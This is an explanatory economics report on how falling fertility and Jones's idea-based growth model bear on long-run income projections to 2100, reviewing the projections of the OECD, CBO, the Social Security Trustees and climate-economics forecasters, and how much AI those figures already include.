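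Demographers usually measure fertility by the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population constant without immigration. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts world fertility at about 5 in 1950 and 2.24 now, and projects that it will fall below 2.1 around 2050. The population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls below that level because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

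Births have since fallen faster than the UN expected. In 37 countries with recent data, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) counted 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN had projected. They conclude in *Terra Incognita* that world fertility is probably already below the replacement level, which they put near 2.2 children per woman because more children die young in poor countries. According to Aris (2026), they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does.

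Fertility is falling most steeply in low- and middle-income countries, which forecasters had relied on to keep the world average up. Thailand's fertility rate is below 1.2 births per woman, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*. Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Tokyo now has higher fertility than Mexico City, Bogotá or Santiago.

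A reasonable guess is that the population will fall 1 percent a year after it peaks. Geruso and Spears put average fertility in the 115 richest countries at 1.5 children per woman. At that level each generation is almost 30 percent smaller than the last, so with 30 years between generations the population eventually shrinks about 1 percent a year. If fertility were 1.8, it would shrink about 0.5 percent a year.

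Population trends matter most for growth in the countries that produce ideas, and these countries' prospects differ widely. Our World in Data finds that the populations of China and South Korea could more than halve by 2100 under the UN's projections. The UN projects that the US population will keep growing through the end of the century, but only because it assumes continued immigration. Without immigration, the US would have 130 million fewer people in 2100 than the UN projects.

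#### How much the peak date matters by 2100

If research effort simply follows world population, Jones's equation gives an income in 2100 of about 1.8 times today's on the UN's projection. The result is also about 1.8 if population stays constant, or if it peaks earlier, in 2056, and then declines by 0.5 percent a year. The levelling-off path, with its immediate decline, gives 1.6.

All of these are far below the 4.4 of the steady path. Most of the gap appears as soon as research effort stops growing faster than the population, whether or not the population shrinks. America sustained its 2 percent growth partly by moving a rising share of people into research, and in Jones's equation that share stops rising immediately. A modeller who uses the levelling-off path for this century is therefore making a pessimistic assumption about research effort, and the demographic forecast has comparatively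 little effect. Demography matters most in later centuries, when it determines whether there is a ceiling.

### More researchers from a smaller population

However, the number of researchers could keep rising for a long time while the population falls. If American women became inventors as often as American men do, women's share of inventors would rise from 12 percent to half, and the country would have about 76 percent more inventors. A worldwide increase of that size would raise the ceiling on income from 1.9 to about 2.3 times today's level.

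Education and economic development in China, India and elsewhere could bring larger gains, up to the three- to sevenfold increase that Jones considers possible. In the table, the share of people doing research rises evenly until 2100 and then stays constant, while the population falls 1 percent a year throughout.

| Share of people doing research | Income in 2100 (today = 1) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
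| No change | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Triples by 2100 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Rises sevenfold by 2100 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Even a sevenfold increase in talent leaves income in 2100 at less than half its level on the steady path. The increase would offset a population decline of 1 percent a year for almost two centuries, but it mostly delays the slowdown and makes people richer when it comes.

By the end of the century, much of the untapped talent will probably be African. Sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's births could rise from nearly 30 percent now to 54 percent in 2100, according to a forecast described by Think Global Health. The number of researchers may depend more on how many of those children get a good education than on whether fertility in Europe recovers slightly. In the same forecast, sub-Saharan fertility is about 1.8 children per woman by 2100, so this supply of new researchers would eventually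 start to shrink too.

Continued urbanisation would also delay the slowdown if people in cities invent more. Jones notes that cities can keep growing while the total population falls. The delay would last only until almost everyone lived in a city.

### Could families get larger again?

The ceiling disappears if fertility returns to replacement and stays there. That alone would not bring back 2 percent growth, because sustaining that rate requires a growing population when ideas get harder to find.

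There is little historical support for a rebound. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, look at the number of children that women born in a given year eventually have. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. They also find that policies to raise births can have large effects on yearly fertility figures while barely affecting lifetime family size. A cash bonus, for example, can persuade couples to have a child sooner without changing how many they have in the end.

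Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, yet its fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87 children per woman in a decade, according to Aris. Policy may still prevent the most extreme declines. BioEdge (2026) reports a forecast that 94 countries and territories will be below 1.3 in 2100 on the most likely path, but only 30 if governments adopt family-support policies. Most countries stay below replacement in both cases.

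The population would also eventually settle at a smaller size if fertility started to rise later, according to the projections in *Long-term population projections* (2024). In Jones's model, that smaller population would add ideas more slowly for as long as it stayed small.

#### Groups that keep having large families

Low fertility might instead reverse itself. Groups that have many children make up a growing share of each generation, and if their children also have large families, average fertility eventually rises. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades.

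Suppose 1 percent of the world's people belong to groups that grow 2 percent a year, while the rest of the population shrinks 1 percent a year. The total population would fall for about 130 years, to roughly 40 percent of its starting size, and then grow again. Income would have no permanent ceiling, but income growth would be very slow for more than a century.

This requires the children to stay in those groups and keep their parents' preferences for many generations. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect that only very religious societies will sustain fertility of even 1.8, which is below replacement. A recovery would help growth only if enough members of these groups did research or other work that produces new ideas. Selection gives good reason to doubt that the population will shrink to nothing, but its effect will probably come too late to change a baseline for this century.

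#### The trap of acting too late

Jones also asks what birth rate a planner would choose. Parents in the model have children because they want them, and ignore the ideas those children may later discover. The planner also counts the value of those ideas. In the numerical example, which sets κ at 0.375, people spend one-eighth of their time having and raising children, and the population falls 0.5 percent a year. The planner would have them spend 46 percent of their time on children. The population would then grow 1.16 percent a year, and income per person 0.43 percent a year, indefinitely.

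This solution is available only for a limited time. As the population shrinks and the stock of ideas grows, one more person's ideas add less in proportion to what people already know. Once new ideas raise productivity by less than about 0.1 percent a year, they no longer justify such large families. The planner may allow some further population growth but eventually lets the population decline, just as parents would have done on their own. After the planner's preferred population growth turns negative, income per person rises only another 31 percent before it stops growing.

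If productivity grows 2 percent a year at first and the population falls 0.5 percent a year, productivity growth takes about 260 years to drop to 0.1 percent. Governments would have a long time to act, but doing so would probably be hard, because it would mean asking people to spend almost half their time on children.

The trap also depends on how the planner values people and consumption. The example uses log utility. If the curvature of utility, γ, is 1.5 instead, the planner never chooses lasting growth, however early the decision comes. A growing population becomes an option again if ideas matter more, for instance if κ is 1.

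### Could fewer people each produce more?

A smaller workforce might inherit more machines and buildings per worker. In 2017, Sasaki and Hoshida found that this could keep income per person growing even as the population fell, but their model assumed that machines and buildings never wear out. Jones points out that the amount per worker can keep rising only if the population shrinks faster than they wear out. Populations are likely to fall by about 1 percent a year or less, while machines and buildings lose 3 to 5 percent of their value a year or more.

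Land doesn't wear out, so each person's share of it would keep growing as the population shrank. But beyond some point, land is a poor substitute for people and ideas. Jones illustrates this by asking whether a Robinson Crusoe alone on an Earth full of land and natural resources would have an extremely high income.

Better education could also offset a good deal of population decline for several decades, since a country with few children can teach each of them more. The demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable, according to IIASA, the research institute where both work.

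Jones replies that if every generation spends 16 years in school, those years would have to make each generation more capable than the last by the same percentage for skills to keep growing at a constant rate forever. Economists have not found rising returns of this kind in data on individual workers. It seems more likely that 16 years of school would give each generation a similarly high level of skill, which would raise the ceiling but not remove it.

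### Theories in which population size does not matter

Some growth theorists reject the premise that a larger population eventually makes people richer by producing more ideas. In their models, a larger population supports more kinds of products, and firms do separate research on each one. If the number of products rises in exact proportion to the population, the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. A shrinking population would have fewer products but could keep improving each as fast as before.

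In these theories, steady growth requires the number of products to fall in proportion to the population, just as it must rise in proportion when the population grows. If the population halved but people still wanted three-quarters of the old range of products, each product would have only two-thirds as many researchers, and improvement would slow. These theories also imply that a constant research effort should keep improving a given product at a constant rate. Bloom and his co-authors found that this was not true of computer chips and several crops. Their evidence makes these theories a weak basis for expecting 2 percent growth with a shrinking population.

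### Do low birth rates slow growth in practice?

The most direct recent evidence seems to contradict Jones. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compares birth rates since 1950 with later growth, across countries and across local labour markets in the United States. Places with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult or in wages, with no loss of total output.

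A country with one fewer birth a year per 100 people had about 22 percent higher output per working-age adult 40 years later, and 29 percent higher after 60 years, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. Acemoglu and his co-authors compared 722 commuting zones in the United States, which are areas where people live and work. Zones where the 1940 birth rate was lower by the same amount had about 16 percent more wage growth between 1960 and 2020, according to the NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026).

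Acemoglu and his co-authors attribute this to technology. When young workers are scarce, firms have more reason to invent and buy machines that replace them. Places with lower birth rates had a larger share of patents for automation and information technology, and more activity in high-tech industries. More schooling and more women working did not explain the pattern.

Their results are good evidence against the claim that an ageing country must fall behind, but they cannot show whether a shrinking world would run short of ideas. A country with few births can still use discoveries made elsewhere. If a worldwide shortage of researchers cut growth by 1 percentage point in every country, the difference between countries with high and low birth rates would stay the same, so their comparison could not detect the slowdown. The same limitation applies to Fernández-Villaverde and Ventura's finding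 that many advanced economies are on similar growth paths per working-age adult.

One part of the study does separate the effect of population size from that of age structure. Military deaths in the Second World War removed mostly young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population without much changing its age structure. Income per person was later higher in countries with more military deaths and lower in countries with more civilian deaths. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the scarcity of young workers, not from population size. The result for civilian deaths is compatible with Jones's theory, although bombing and occupation could have lowered later incomes in many other ways.

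The gains from scarce labour also look more like a rise in the level of income than a permanently higher growth rate. An increase of 29 percent over 60 years adds about 0.4 percentage points a year, and a country can repeat it only if its birth rate falls again. The world's birth rate has dropped from 3.78 per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71, so it cannot fall by that much again. If it soon fell by another 1 per 100 people and this had the full effect, income in 2100 on the levelling-off path would be about 2.1 times today's instead of 1.6.

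A proper test would need a population that shrank or stayed small without access to anyone else's ideas. The closest cases are prehistoric. Jones cites work by Michael Kremer on Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years, and on nearby Flinders Island, whose small population died out. Kremer thought such losses of knowledge probably had limited importance for the world as a whole, and modern societies store knowledge far more securely. In Jones's model, however, incomes would fall rather than level off if a shrinking population forgot ideas at a constant rate.

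## What do governments and international bodies project?

Governments project growth decades ahead to find out whether they can afford pensions, health care and debt. Their forecasters estimate the number of future workers, assume a rate at which each worker becomes more efficient, and let the stock of equipment grow to match. They seldom model the discovery of ideas. The assumed efficiency rate has the largest effect on projected income per person.

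### How the OECD builds its scenarios

The OECD updates its long-run scenarios every two or three years, and the 2025 edition is the first to run to 2100. It uses the equation Y = (E × L)^0.67 × K^0.33 and projects each input separately for 139 countries and for three groups of the remaining countries.

1. Employment (L) starts from the UN's central population projection for people aged 15 to 74. The OECD then follows each generation through working life. If today's 40-year-old women work more than their mothers did at that age, the projection carries the difference into their fifties and sixties.
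2. Investment adjusts slowly until the capital stock (K) equals 3.4 years of output, a past average for advanced countries. Once that ratio is steady, output per worker grows exactly as fast as labour efficiency.
3. Growth in labour efficiency (E) is a sum of parts. To 2050, Guillemette gets a world average of 1.3 percent a year from 1 percent of technical progress, plus 0.6 points of catch-up by poorer countries, minus 0.1 for climate damage and 0.2 for "momentum". Momentum is whatever part of a country's recent growth the other terms cannot explain.

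Guillemette used data for 1996 to 2023 to estimate how fast countries catch up and how momentum fades. The 1 percent rate of technical progress is an assumption that roughly matches the average growth of labour efficiency in the advanced G20 economies over the past 30 years. It applies to every country in every year to 2100.

These rules produce the slowdown path, in which growth of world output per person settles at 1.25 percent by 2050. Guillemette reports in *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation* that growth in total output falls further, to 2.7 percent in the early 2030s, 2.1 percent in the early 2040s and 1.3 percent in the second half of the century. China accounts for much of that fall, since it contributes almost a third of world growth today and none by the late 2050s.

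### What the 1 percent does

Before 2019, the OECD assumed technical progress of 1.5 percent. It lowered the figure because productivity had slowed across the advanced economies. Restoring the old rate would raise projected world income per person in 2100 by about 45 percent, from 2.8 to roughly 4 times today's level. The steady path reaches 4.4 times, so most of the gap between the two paths comes from the OECD's lower rate, which it based on recent averages.

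The 1.25 percent is also an average for the world. The OECD treats the United States as the frontier, so American workers gain nothing from catch-up, and their efficiency grows at close to 1 percent once momentum has faded. The OECD figure for modelling frontier growth is therefore about 1 percent. Under the same rules, growth in every other country also falls to 1 percent eventually, though for most of them only after 2100. The slowdown path stays at 1.25 percent forever, so in that respect it is slightly more optimistic than its source.

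The momentum term is also optimistic. In many OECD countries, labour efficiency is growing more slowly than the other terms predict, and the OECD assumes that half of this shortfall disappears every six years. A country whose growth is now 1 percentage point below the predicted rate would be only a quarter of a point below it after 12 years. Guillemette describes the causes of these shortfalls as "persistent, but not permanent". If Europe's weak productivity has lasting causes, the projection for Europe is too high.

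### Putting the American projections on one footing

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects total output, so comparing its figures with growth rates per person requires adjusting for population growth. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the output the economy can sustain will grow 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. Over the 30 years to 2056, CBO expects total output to grow 1.7 percent a year on average, slowing to 1.5 percent by the end.

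In 2025, CBO projected that the US population would grow from 350 million to 372 million over 30 years, or 0.2 percent a year. Subtracting that from projected GDP growth leaves about 1.5 percent a year per person. This estimate is rough because the two growth rates come from different editions of CBO's projections.

*The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university group, provides a check on official projections. It projects that total output will grow 1.8 percent a year in the first decade, 1.6 percent in the second and 1.3 percent in the third, while annual population growth falls from 0.47 percent to 0.08 percent. If population growth falls evenly, output per person grows about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 percent a year in the three decades.

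Each year, the trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, test whether it can pay its benefits for the next 75 years. In their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, output per hour grows 1.63 percent a year from 2032 to 2100 in the central case, 1.93 percent in the optimistic case and 1.33 percent in the pessimistic one.

| Projection | Period | Measure | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
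| Guillemette, world | 2050–2100 | Output per person | 1.25 |
| Guillemette, technical progress | To 2100 | Labour efficiency | 1.0 |
| CBO | 2026–2056 | Output per person | About 1.5 |
| CBO | 2026–2036 | Output per hour | 1.3 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2027–2056 | Output per person | 1.4, falling to 1.2 |
| Social Security Trustees, central | 2032–2100 | Output per hour | 1.63 |
| Social Security Trustees, range | Long run | Output per hour | 1.33 to 1.93 |

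The CBO figure for output per hour comes from *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (Munnell 2026), which compares it with the Trustees' assumption. If birth rates fall, output per person can grow faster than output per hour for a few decades, because there are fewer children for each worker. Ageing has the opposite effect. In the Penn Wharton projection, the share of people aged 16 and over who work or look for work falls from 64.5 to 62.2 percent, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage point a year.

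Over 75 years, the Trustees' three rates would multiply output per hour by 2.7, 3.4 or 4.2. Even the optimistic case is slightly below the steady path.

The White House budget office forecasts much faster growth, putting growth in output per hour at 2.41 percent for 2035, the last year of its projection. According to AEI, the administration expects total output to grow 3 percent a year, compared with 1.8 percent at CBO. Neither figure is much of a guide to 2060, and output per hour has grown 1.8 percent a year since 2019, even in what looks like a good period for productivity.

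### Where the Trustees' 1.63 percent comes from

The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) shows the calculation. Businesses and farms produce 76 percent of GDP, and the Trustees assume their output per hour will grow 2 percent a year, which contributes 1.52 points. Government and non-profit organisations produce 17 percent and contribute nothing, because statisticians value their output at what it costs to produce, so measured output per hour can hardly rise. The remaining 7 percent is mostly the housing that owners provide for themselves. The Trustees assume this part keeps pace with the whole economy, which adds the last 0.11 points.

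The historical figures also use zero for government, so that assumption doesn't make the projection pessimistic by comparison. Output per hour in the whole economy grew 1.60 percent a year from 1969 to 2019, and the Trustees expect it to grow slightly faster in the future. They project slower growth in total output, 1.7 percent a year after 2035 compared with 2.8 percent in the past, mainly because the working-age population will grow more slowly.

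The central case is more optimistic than it first appears. The actuaries say they allow for foreseeable changes such as slower gains in schooling, yet their rate is no lower than the historical average, which past gains in schooling helped to produce. Jones attributes half a percentage point of past annual growth to rising schooling. If schooling stops rising, another source of growth has to speed up to keep output per hour growing at 1.63 percent.

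Private forecasts are close to the Trustees' projection. S&P Global expects output per hour in nonfarm businesses to grow 2.04 percent a year from 2035 to 2055, and Moody's Analytics expects 2.13 percent from 2036 to 2056. CBO's 1.3 percent is much closer to the whole economy's rate of 1.20 percent between 2007 and 2019. The disagreement is largely about whether those 12 years or the last 50 are the better guide to future growth.

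### Fewer births, but the same productivity growth

The biggest change in the Social Security Trustees' 2026 assumptions was a cut in the long-run fertility rate from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. The new rate is still above the current rate of 1.59 and the 1.53 that CBO assumes from 2035. Together with lower immigration, the cut reduced the projected number of workers and total GDP, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The Trustees kept the long-run growth rate of output per hour at 1.63 percent.

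Jones's theory implies that it should have fallen. A drop in fertility from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman makes each generation about 8 percent smaller than it would have been, which slows population growth by nearly 0.3 points a year if generations are 30 years apart. With a scale effect of one-third, income growth would eventually be about 0.1 point lower if fertility fell by the same proportion in every country that produces ideas.

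The OECD also projects technical progress separately from population. It keeps technical progress at 1 percent after the early 2080s, when the world's working-age population starts to shrink. The forecasters have all assumed, without testing it, that a smaller population discovers ideas as fast as a larger one, so their projections are not evidence against the levelling-off path.

### How much AI is already in the numbers?

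CBO projects that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, a figure the wire reporters Lawder and Cowan also give. That would leave output about 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would otherwise be.

A baseline that excludes only transformative AI can keep so small a boost. To exclude generative AI altogether, a modeller would

1. subtract 0.1 points from growth in each year to 2036,
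2. return to CBO's own growth rate after that, and
3. keep the level of output about 1 percent lower in every later year.

It would be a mistake in the second step to subtract 0.1 percentage points from growth in every year to 2100. That would lower output in 2100 by about 7 percent, and it assumes that AI keeps adding to growth for decades beyond the period CBO describes. For Jones's planner with γ = 2 and baseline growth of 1.3 percent, the permanent subtraction would raise the risk cutoff from 6.4 to 6.7 percent, while subtracting only during CBO's period would raise it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

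This correction removes only the productivity gain. It doesn't remove the output added by spending on data centres, which Furman estimates has raised the level of GDP by well under 1 percent.

After the correction, CBO projects that output per hour will grow about 1.2 percent a year to 2036, the same rate as between 2007 and 2019. CBO therefore seems to expect little recovery from those weak years, apart from the effect of AI.

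AI's effect is harder to remove from the Trustees' figures, because the Trustees never quantify it. They raised projected growth in output per hour by 0.05 percentage points a year for 2025 to 2035 only, which makes output per hour about half a percent higher by 2035. Munnell finds the increase unpersuasive, since the accompanying memo reaches no conclusion on whether productivity growth will speed up. The memo describes AI as a new general-purpose technology, like electricity, but reports no consensus on how large its effect will be or how long it will last.

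The actuaries add that any boost from AI would help lift growth from its recent slow pace to the long-run average they already assume. So the Trustees' 1.63 percent may include some growth from AI, even though the rate is based on history. If growth without AI stayed at its 2007–2019 pace, AI's implicit contribution would be 0.4 percentage points. That is probably far too high, because growth had already recovered to 1.8 percent a year after 2019, and the Federal Reserve economists attribute little of that recovery to AI. Still, the uncertainty about AI's contribution is larger than CBO's entire explicit adjustment.

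The OECD makes no separate allowance for AI in its assumption of 1 percent technical progress. It sees early, tentative signs of AI in recent American productivity figures, and any boost to growth could enter its scenarios through momentum, but it would soon fade. If AI accounted for 0.3 points of American growth at the start of the projection, that contribution would halve every six years and leave output less than 3 percent higher in the long run. The OECD had already lowered its assumption to 1 percent by 2019, before generative AI was in wide use, so its scenarios are the easiest official source to use as a baseline without AI.

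CBO's forecast reflects economic developments up to early December 2025, and the Trustees set their assumptions in February 2026. Later editions will probably include more of AI's economic effects, so a modeller should record which edition a baseline comes from and not simply update to the newest.

### How earlier projections have fared

Official forecasters have mostly revised their long-run assumptions downward. The OECD cut its assumed rate of technical progress by a third. The Social Security Trustees lowered their assumption for growth in output per hour from 1.68 percent in 2015 to 1.63 percent by 2019. Munnell finds that worse economic assumptions are the second-largest cause of the growth in Social Security's projected deficit since 1983, when Congress last repaired the program's finances. The changes are chiefly lower assumed productivity growth and the effects of the Great Recession.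 The largest cause is that the 75-year projection window has moved forward to include more years of deficit.

Births show the same pattern. After the Great Recession, many observers expected American fertility to rebound with the economy, but it kept falling. The Trustees were slow to respond, and their 2025 report still assumed that fertility would rise to 1.90 children per woman in the long run.

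Cutting the growth assumption can also be a mistake. In 2019, an outside expert panel advised the Trustees to lower productivity growth to 1.55 percent. They kept it at 1.63 percent, and growth has averaged 1.8 percent since then. Six years is too short to judge a 75-year assumption, but so far the panel's advice would have made the forecast worse.

The Social Security Administration's own productivity data allow a longer test. Suppose a forecaster at each turning point had assumed that productivity would keep growing at its average rate since 1948.

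| Forecast made in | Rate extended, percent a year | What followed, percent a year | Error in the level of output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 2.8 | 1.3 (to 1995) | 38 percent too high |
| 1995 | 2.1 | 2.5 (to 2005) | 4 percent too low |
| 2005 | 2.1 | 1.4 (to 2024) | 16 percent too high |

The test is harsh because it uses the years when growth changed, and the first forecast is based on only 25 years of data. The Trustees also avoid one source of error by leaving out the gains from workers moving off farms, a shift that cannot happen again on the same scale. Even so, growth each time differed from the extended average by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or more, while the Trustees' optimistic and pessimistic cases are only 0.3 points either side of the central one. Fast and slow periods partly cancel out over 75 years, but they may not cancel out in the first few decades,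 which matter most to a planner who discounts the future.

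## What do climate models and forecasters expect to 2100?

Official economic forecasters rarely look more than 75 years ahead, but climate economists have to because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Governments use their work to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that the calculation has to count damage 200 to 300 years into the future.

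Future income affects the social cost of carbon in three ways. A richer world tends to emit more, at least until clean energy is cheap. Economists also usually assume that damage in dollars rises with the size of the economy. And under the Ramsey rule, a dollar of damage counts for less if the people who suffer it are richer. Over 275 years, income would rise about 15-fold at 1 percent a year and about 230-fold at 2 percent. Past revisions to the social cost of carbon have come mainly from new projections of income, population and emissions, and much less from better climate science.

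For years, US officials used five scenarios that ended in 2100 and gave each the same probability. To extend the scenarios to 2300, they assumed that GDP and population growth would decline linearly to zero. A National Academies panel pointed out in 2017 that they had given no reason for either choice. The US government has therefore used a baseline in which growth stops, although growth declines far more slowly than on the levelling-off path.

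### Five storylines

Most climate research now uses the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about the coming century. Researchers wrote them mainly for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Expert groups turned each storyline into projections of births, deaths, migration and schooling. Economists then put these projections into growth models in which poorer countries catch up with the most productive ones at a speed chosen to fit the storyline.

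| Pathway | Storyline | Growth of world income per person, 2010–2100, percent a year | Income in 2100 (2010 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Cooperation, education and clean technology | 2.4 | 8 |
| SSP2 | Past trends continue | 2.0 | 6 |
| SSP3 | Rival blocs, with little trade or investment in schooling | 0.9 | 2 |
| SSP4 | Deep inequality within and between countries | 1.5 | 4 |
| SSP5 | Rapid growth powered by fossil fuels | 3.0 | 14 |

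The figures are approximate and come from the OECD's version of the original projections, published in 2017. A 2024 update added newer data and short-term forecasts but kept the five storylines.

The 2 percent growth rate in SSP2 is a world average that includes a lot of catch-up growth. Growth in frontier economies is slower, so anyone who uses 2 percent for the United States is assuming faster growth than SSP2 projects.

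The SSPs also pair larger populations with slower income growth, the opposite of what Jones's theory predicts. SSP3 has the most people in 2100 and the slowest growth, while SSP1 and SSP5 have the fewest people and the fastest growth. In the storylines, better schooling both lowers birth rates and raises productivity. The growth models have no term for a shortage of people to discover ideas, so like the official projections, they don't test whether a shrinking population would slow growth.

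The five SSPs have no assigned probabilities, and their designers have warned against using them as a probability distribution. The designers chose futures that would pose very different problems for cutting emissions and adapting to warming, whether or not those futures were likely. Which future comes about also depends on choices that governments haven't made yet. The average growth rate of the five pathways is about 2 percent, but that isn't a forecast, because a different set of storylines would have a different average.

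### Putting odds on a century of growth

In a 2018 paper, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus attached probabilities to long-run growth. They asked economists for low, middle and high percentiles of future growth in six groups of countries. They also made an estimate from past data, using a statistical method designed for slow-moving trends. Their main result was a median growth rate of 2.1 percent a year for world income per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a two-in-three chance that growth will be between 1.0 and 3.2 percent, and a one-in-six chance that it will be below 1.0 percent. They found that the SSPs understated the experts' uncertainty.

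Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, relied on history alone. They used income per person in 113 countries, home to 97 percent of the world's people, from 1900 to 2017. They first smoothed out movements lasting less than about 15 years, such as recessions. Each country's income is then the sum of two parts:

income = shared frontier + the country's gap from the frontier

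Everything is in logarithms. The frontier follows the average of the OECD countries, and its growth rate can drift over time. The gaps typically take a century or more to halve.

The model's median forecast for the next 100 years is growth of 1.9 percent a year at the frontier and 2.0 percent for the world. The ranges around these medians are wide. For the United States, the model gives a two-thirds chance of average growth between 0.7 and 2.6 percent. After a century, Americans would be twice as rich at the low end and 13 times as rich at the high end.

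The steady path and the slowdown path both fall well inside this range. The levelling-off path averages about 0.5 percent a year over its first century, slightly below the range. The model therefore implies that such slow growth is unlikely but far from impossible, even though it does not account for falling birth rates.

The width of the range depends partly on how far Müller and colleagues assumed the frontier's growth rate was likely to drift. They had to choose a starting estimate, and 118 years of data barely changed it. When they allowed more drift, the range widened and the median fell, because the model then gave more weight to the slow growth of the OECD countries after the early 1990s.

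#### The Resources for the Future projections

Rennert's group, led by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, combined this statistical model with expert judgment. The group interviewed ten specialists in economic growth and macroeconomics for about two hours each in 2019 or 2020. The experts first answered 11 test questions whose answers the interviewers knew, so that the researchers could give more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty realistically. They then gave a median and extreme percentiles for income per person in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

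Most of the forecasters expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. Their combined median was lower than the statistical model's at every date, and their range was narrower. Their combined forecast gave a 1 percent chance of long-run growth below −0.6 percent a year and a 1 percent chance of growth above 4.4 percent. The researchers used these answers to adjust the statistical model's simulations for individual countries. The dataset published with *The Social Cost of Carbon* contains 10,000 simulated futures, which the US Environmental Protection Agency used in its 2023 estimates of the social cost of carbon.

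Rennert and colleagues dropped one expert's answers because they included events that would end civilisation, which were outside the survey's scope. That makes sense for pricing carbon, but a model of extinction risk that uses these projections as a no-AI baseline may need to include such events if the world without AI is itself dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest.

They also asked the experts to leave out the effects of further climate change. Only two of the ten changed their figures. Several others said they couldn't separate climate change from their many other reasons for expecting low growth. Subtracting climate damage from these projections could therefore count some of that damage twice.

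The same project extended the UN's population forecasts to 2300. Its median forecast for that year is 7.5 billion people, with a 90 percent range from 2.8 billion to 20.5 billion. Even the low end implies an average decline of about 0.4 percent a year from today, much slower than the 1 percent on the levelling-off path. But the project built on the UN's 2019 forecasts, which predate the recent fall in births.

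| Forecast | What it covers | Median, percent a year | Range, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus | World income per person, 2010–2100 | 2.1 | About 1.0 to 3.2 (two-thirds) |
| Müller and colleagues | World income per person, next 100 years | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 (two-thirds) |
| Müller and colleagues | Frontier income per person, next 100 years | 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.7 (two-thirds) |
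| Rennert and colleagues, expert survey | OECD income per person, long run | Below the statistical model's | −0.6 to 4.4 (98 percent) |

These results all suggest a standard deviation of roughly 1 percentage point, though they aren't independent because they draw on much the same history and related statistical methods. Official forecasters' ranges still look narrow by comparison. The Social Security Trustees' optimistic and pessimistic cases for growth in output per hour are only 0.6 percentage points apart. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* describes a statistical projection of the same measure with a median of 1.5 percent and a 68 percent range of 1 to 2 percent.

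### Forecasts made with AI in mind

Most of these long-run forecasts were made before economists paid serious attention to AI. The original SSP projections came out in 2017 and Christensen's paper in 2018. Müller's data end in 2017, and the Resources for the Future interviews finished in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The experts in those interviews most often attributed high growth to rapid technological progress, so the top of their range may include something like transformative AI. Their medians are probably close to what economists would have called a normal future before they took AI seriously.

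For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. Respondents forecast growth in total US GDP, first based on everything they expected to happen, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress.

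The median economist expected GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. For the later period, the superforecasters also said 2.5 percent, the public 2.8 percent and the AI specialists 3.0 percent. The paper compares these answers with typical forecasts from governments and private firms, which it gives as 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

The 1.7 percent figure is the less well supported of the two reference figures. In the paper's detailed comparison, most medium-run forecasts are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, though the White House budget office forecasts 2.8. Only two forecasts reach the late 2040s, at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. All these figures are for growth in total output. If the US population grows 0.2 percent a year, as CBO projects, 2.5 percent becomes about 2.3 percent per person, and 1.7 percent about 1.5.

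The 0.8-point gap between the economists' long-run forecast and the reference forecast is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect, because the economists may be more optimistic than official forecasters about everything else, and some of the official forecasts already include a small effect from AI. The survey had no question about how fast the economy would grow without AI, and even its slow scenario has AI handling half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.

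In the rapid scenario, which is closer to transformative AI, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 if it happened was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. The AI specialists' median was 5.3 percent. Both medians are far below the 10 percent that Jones uses for a world with AI.

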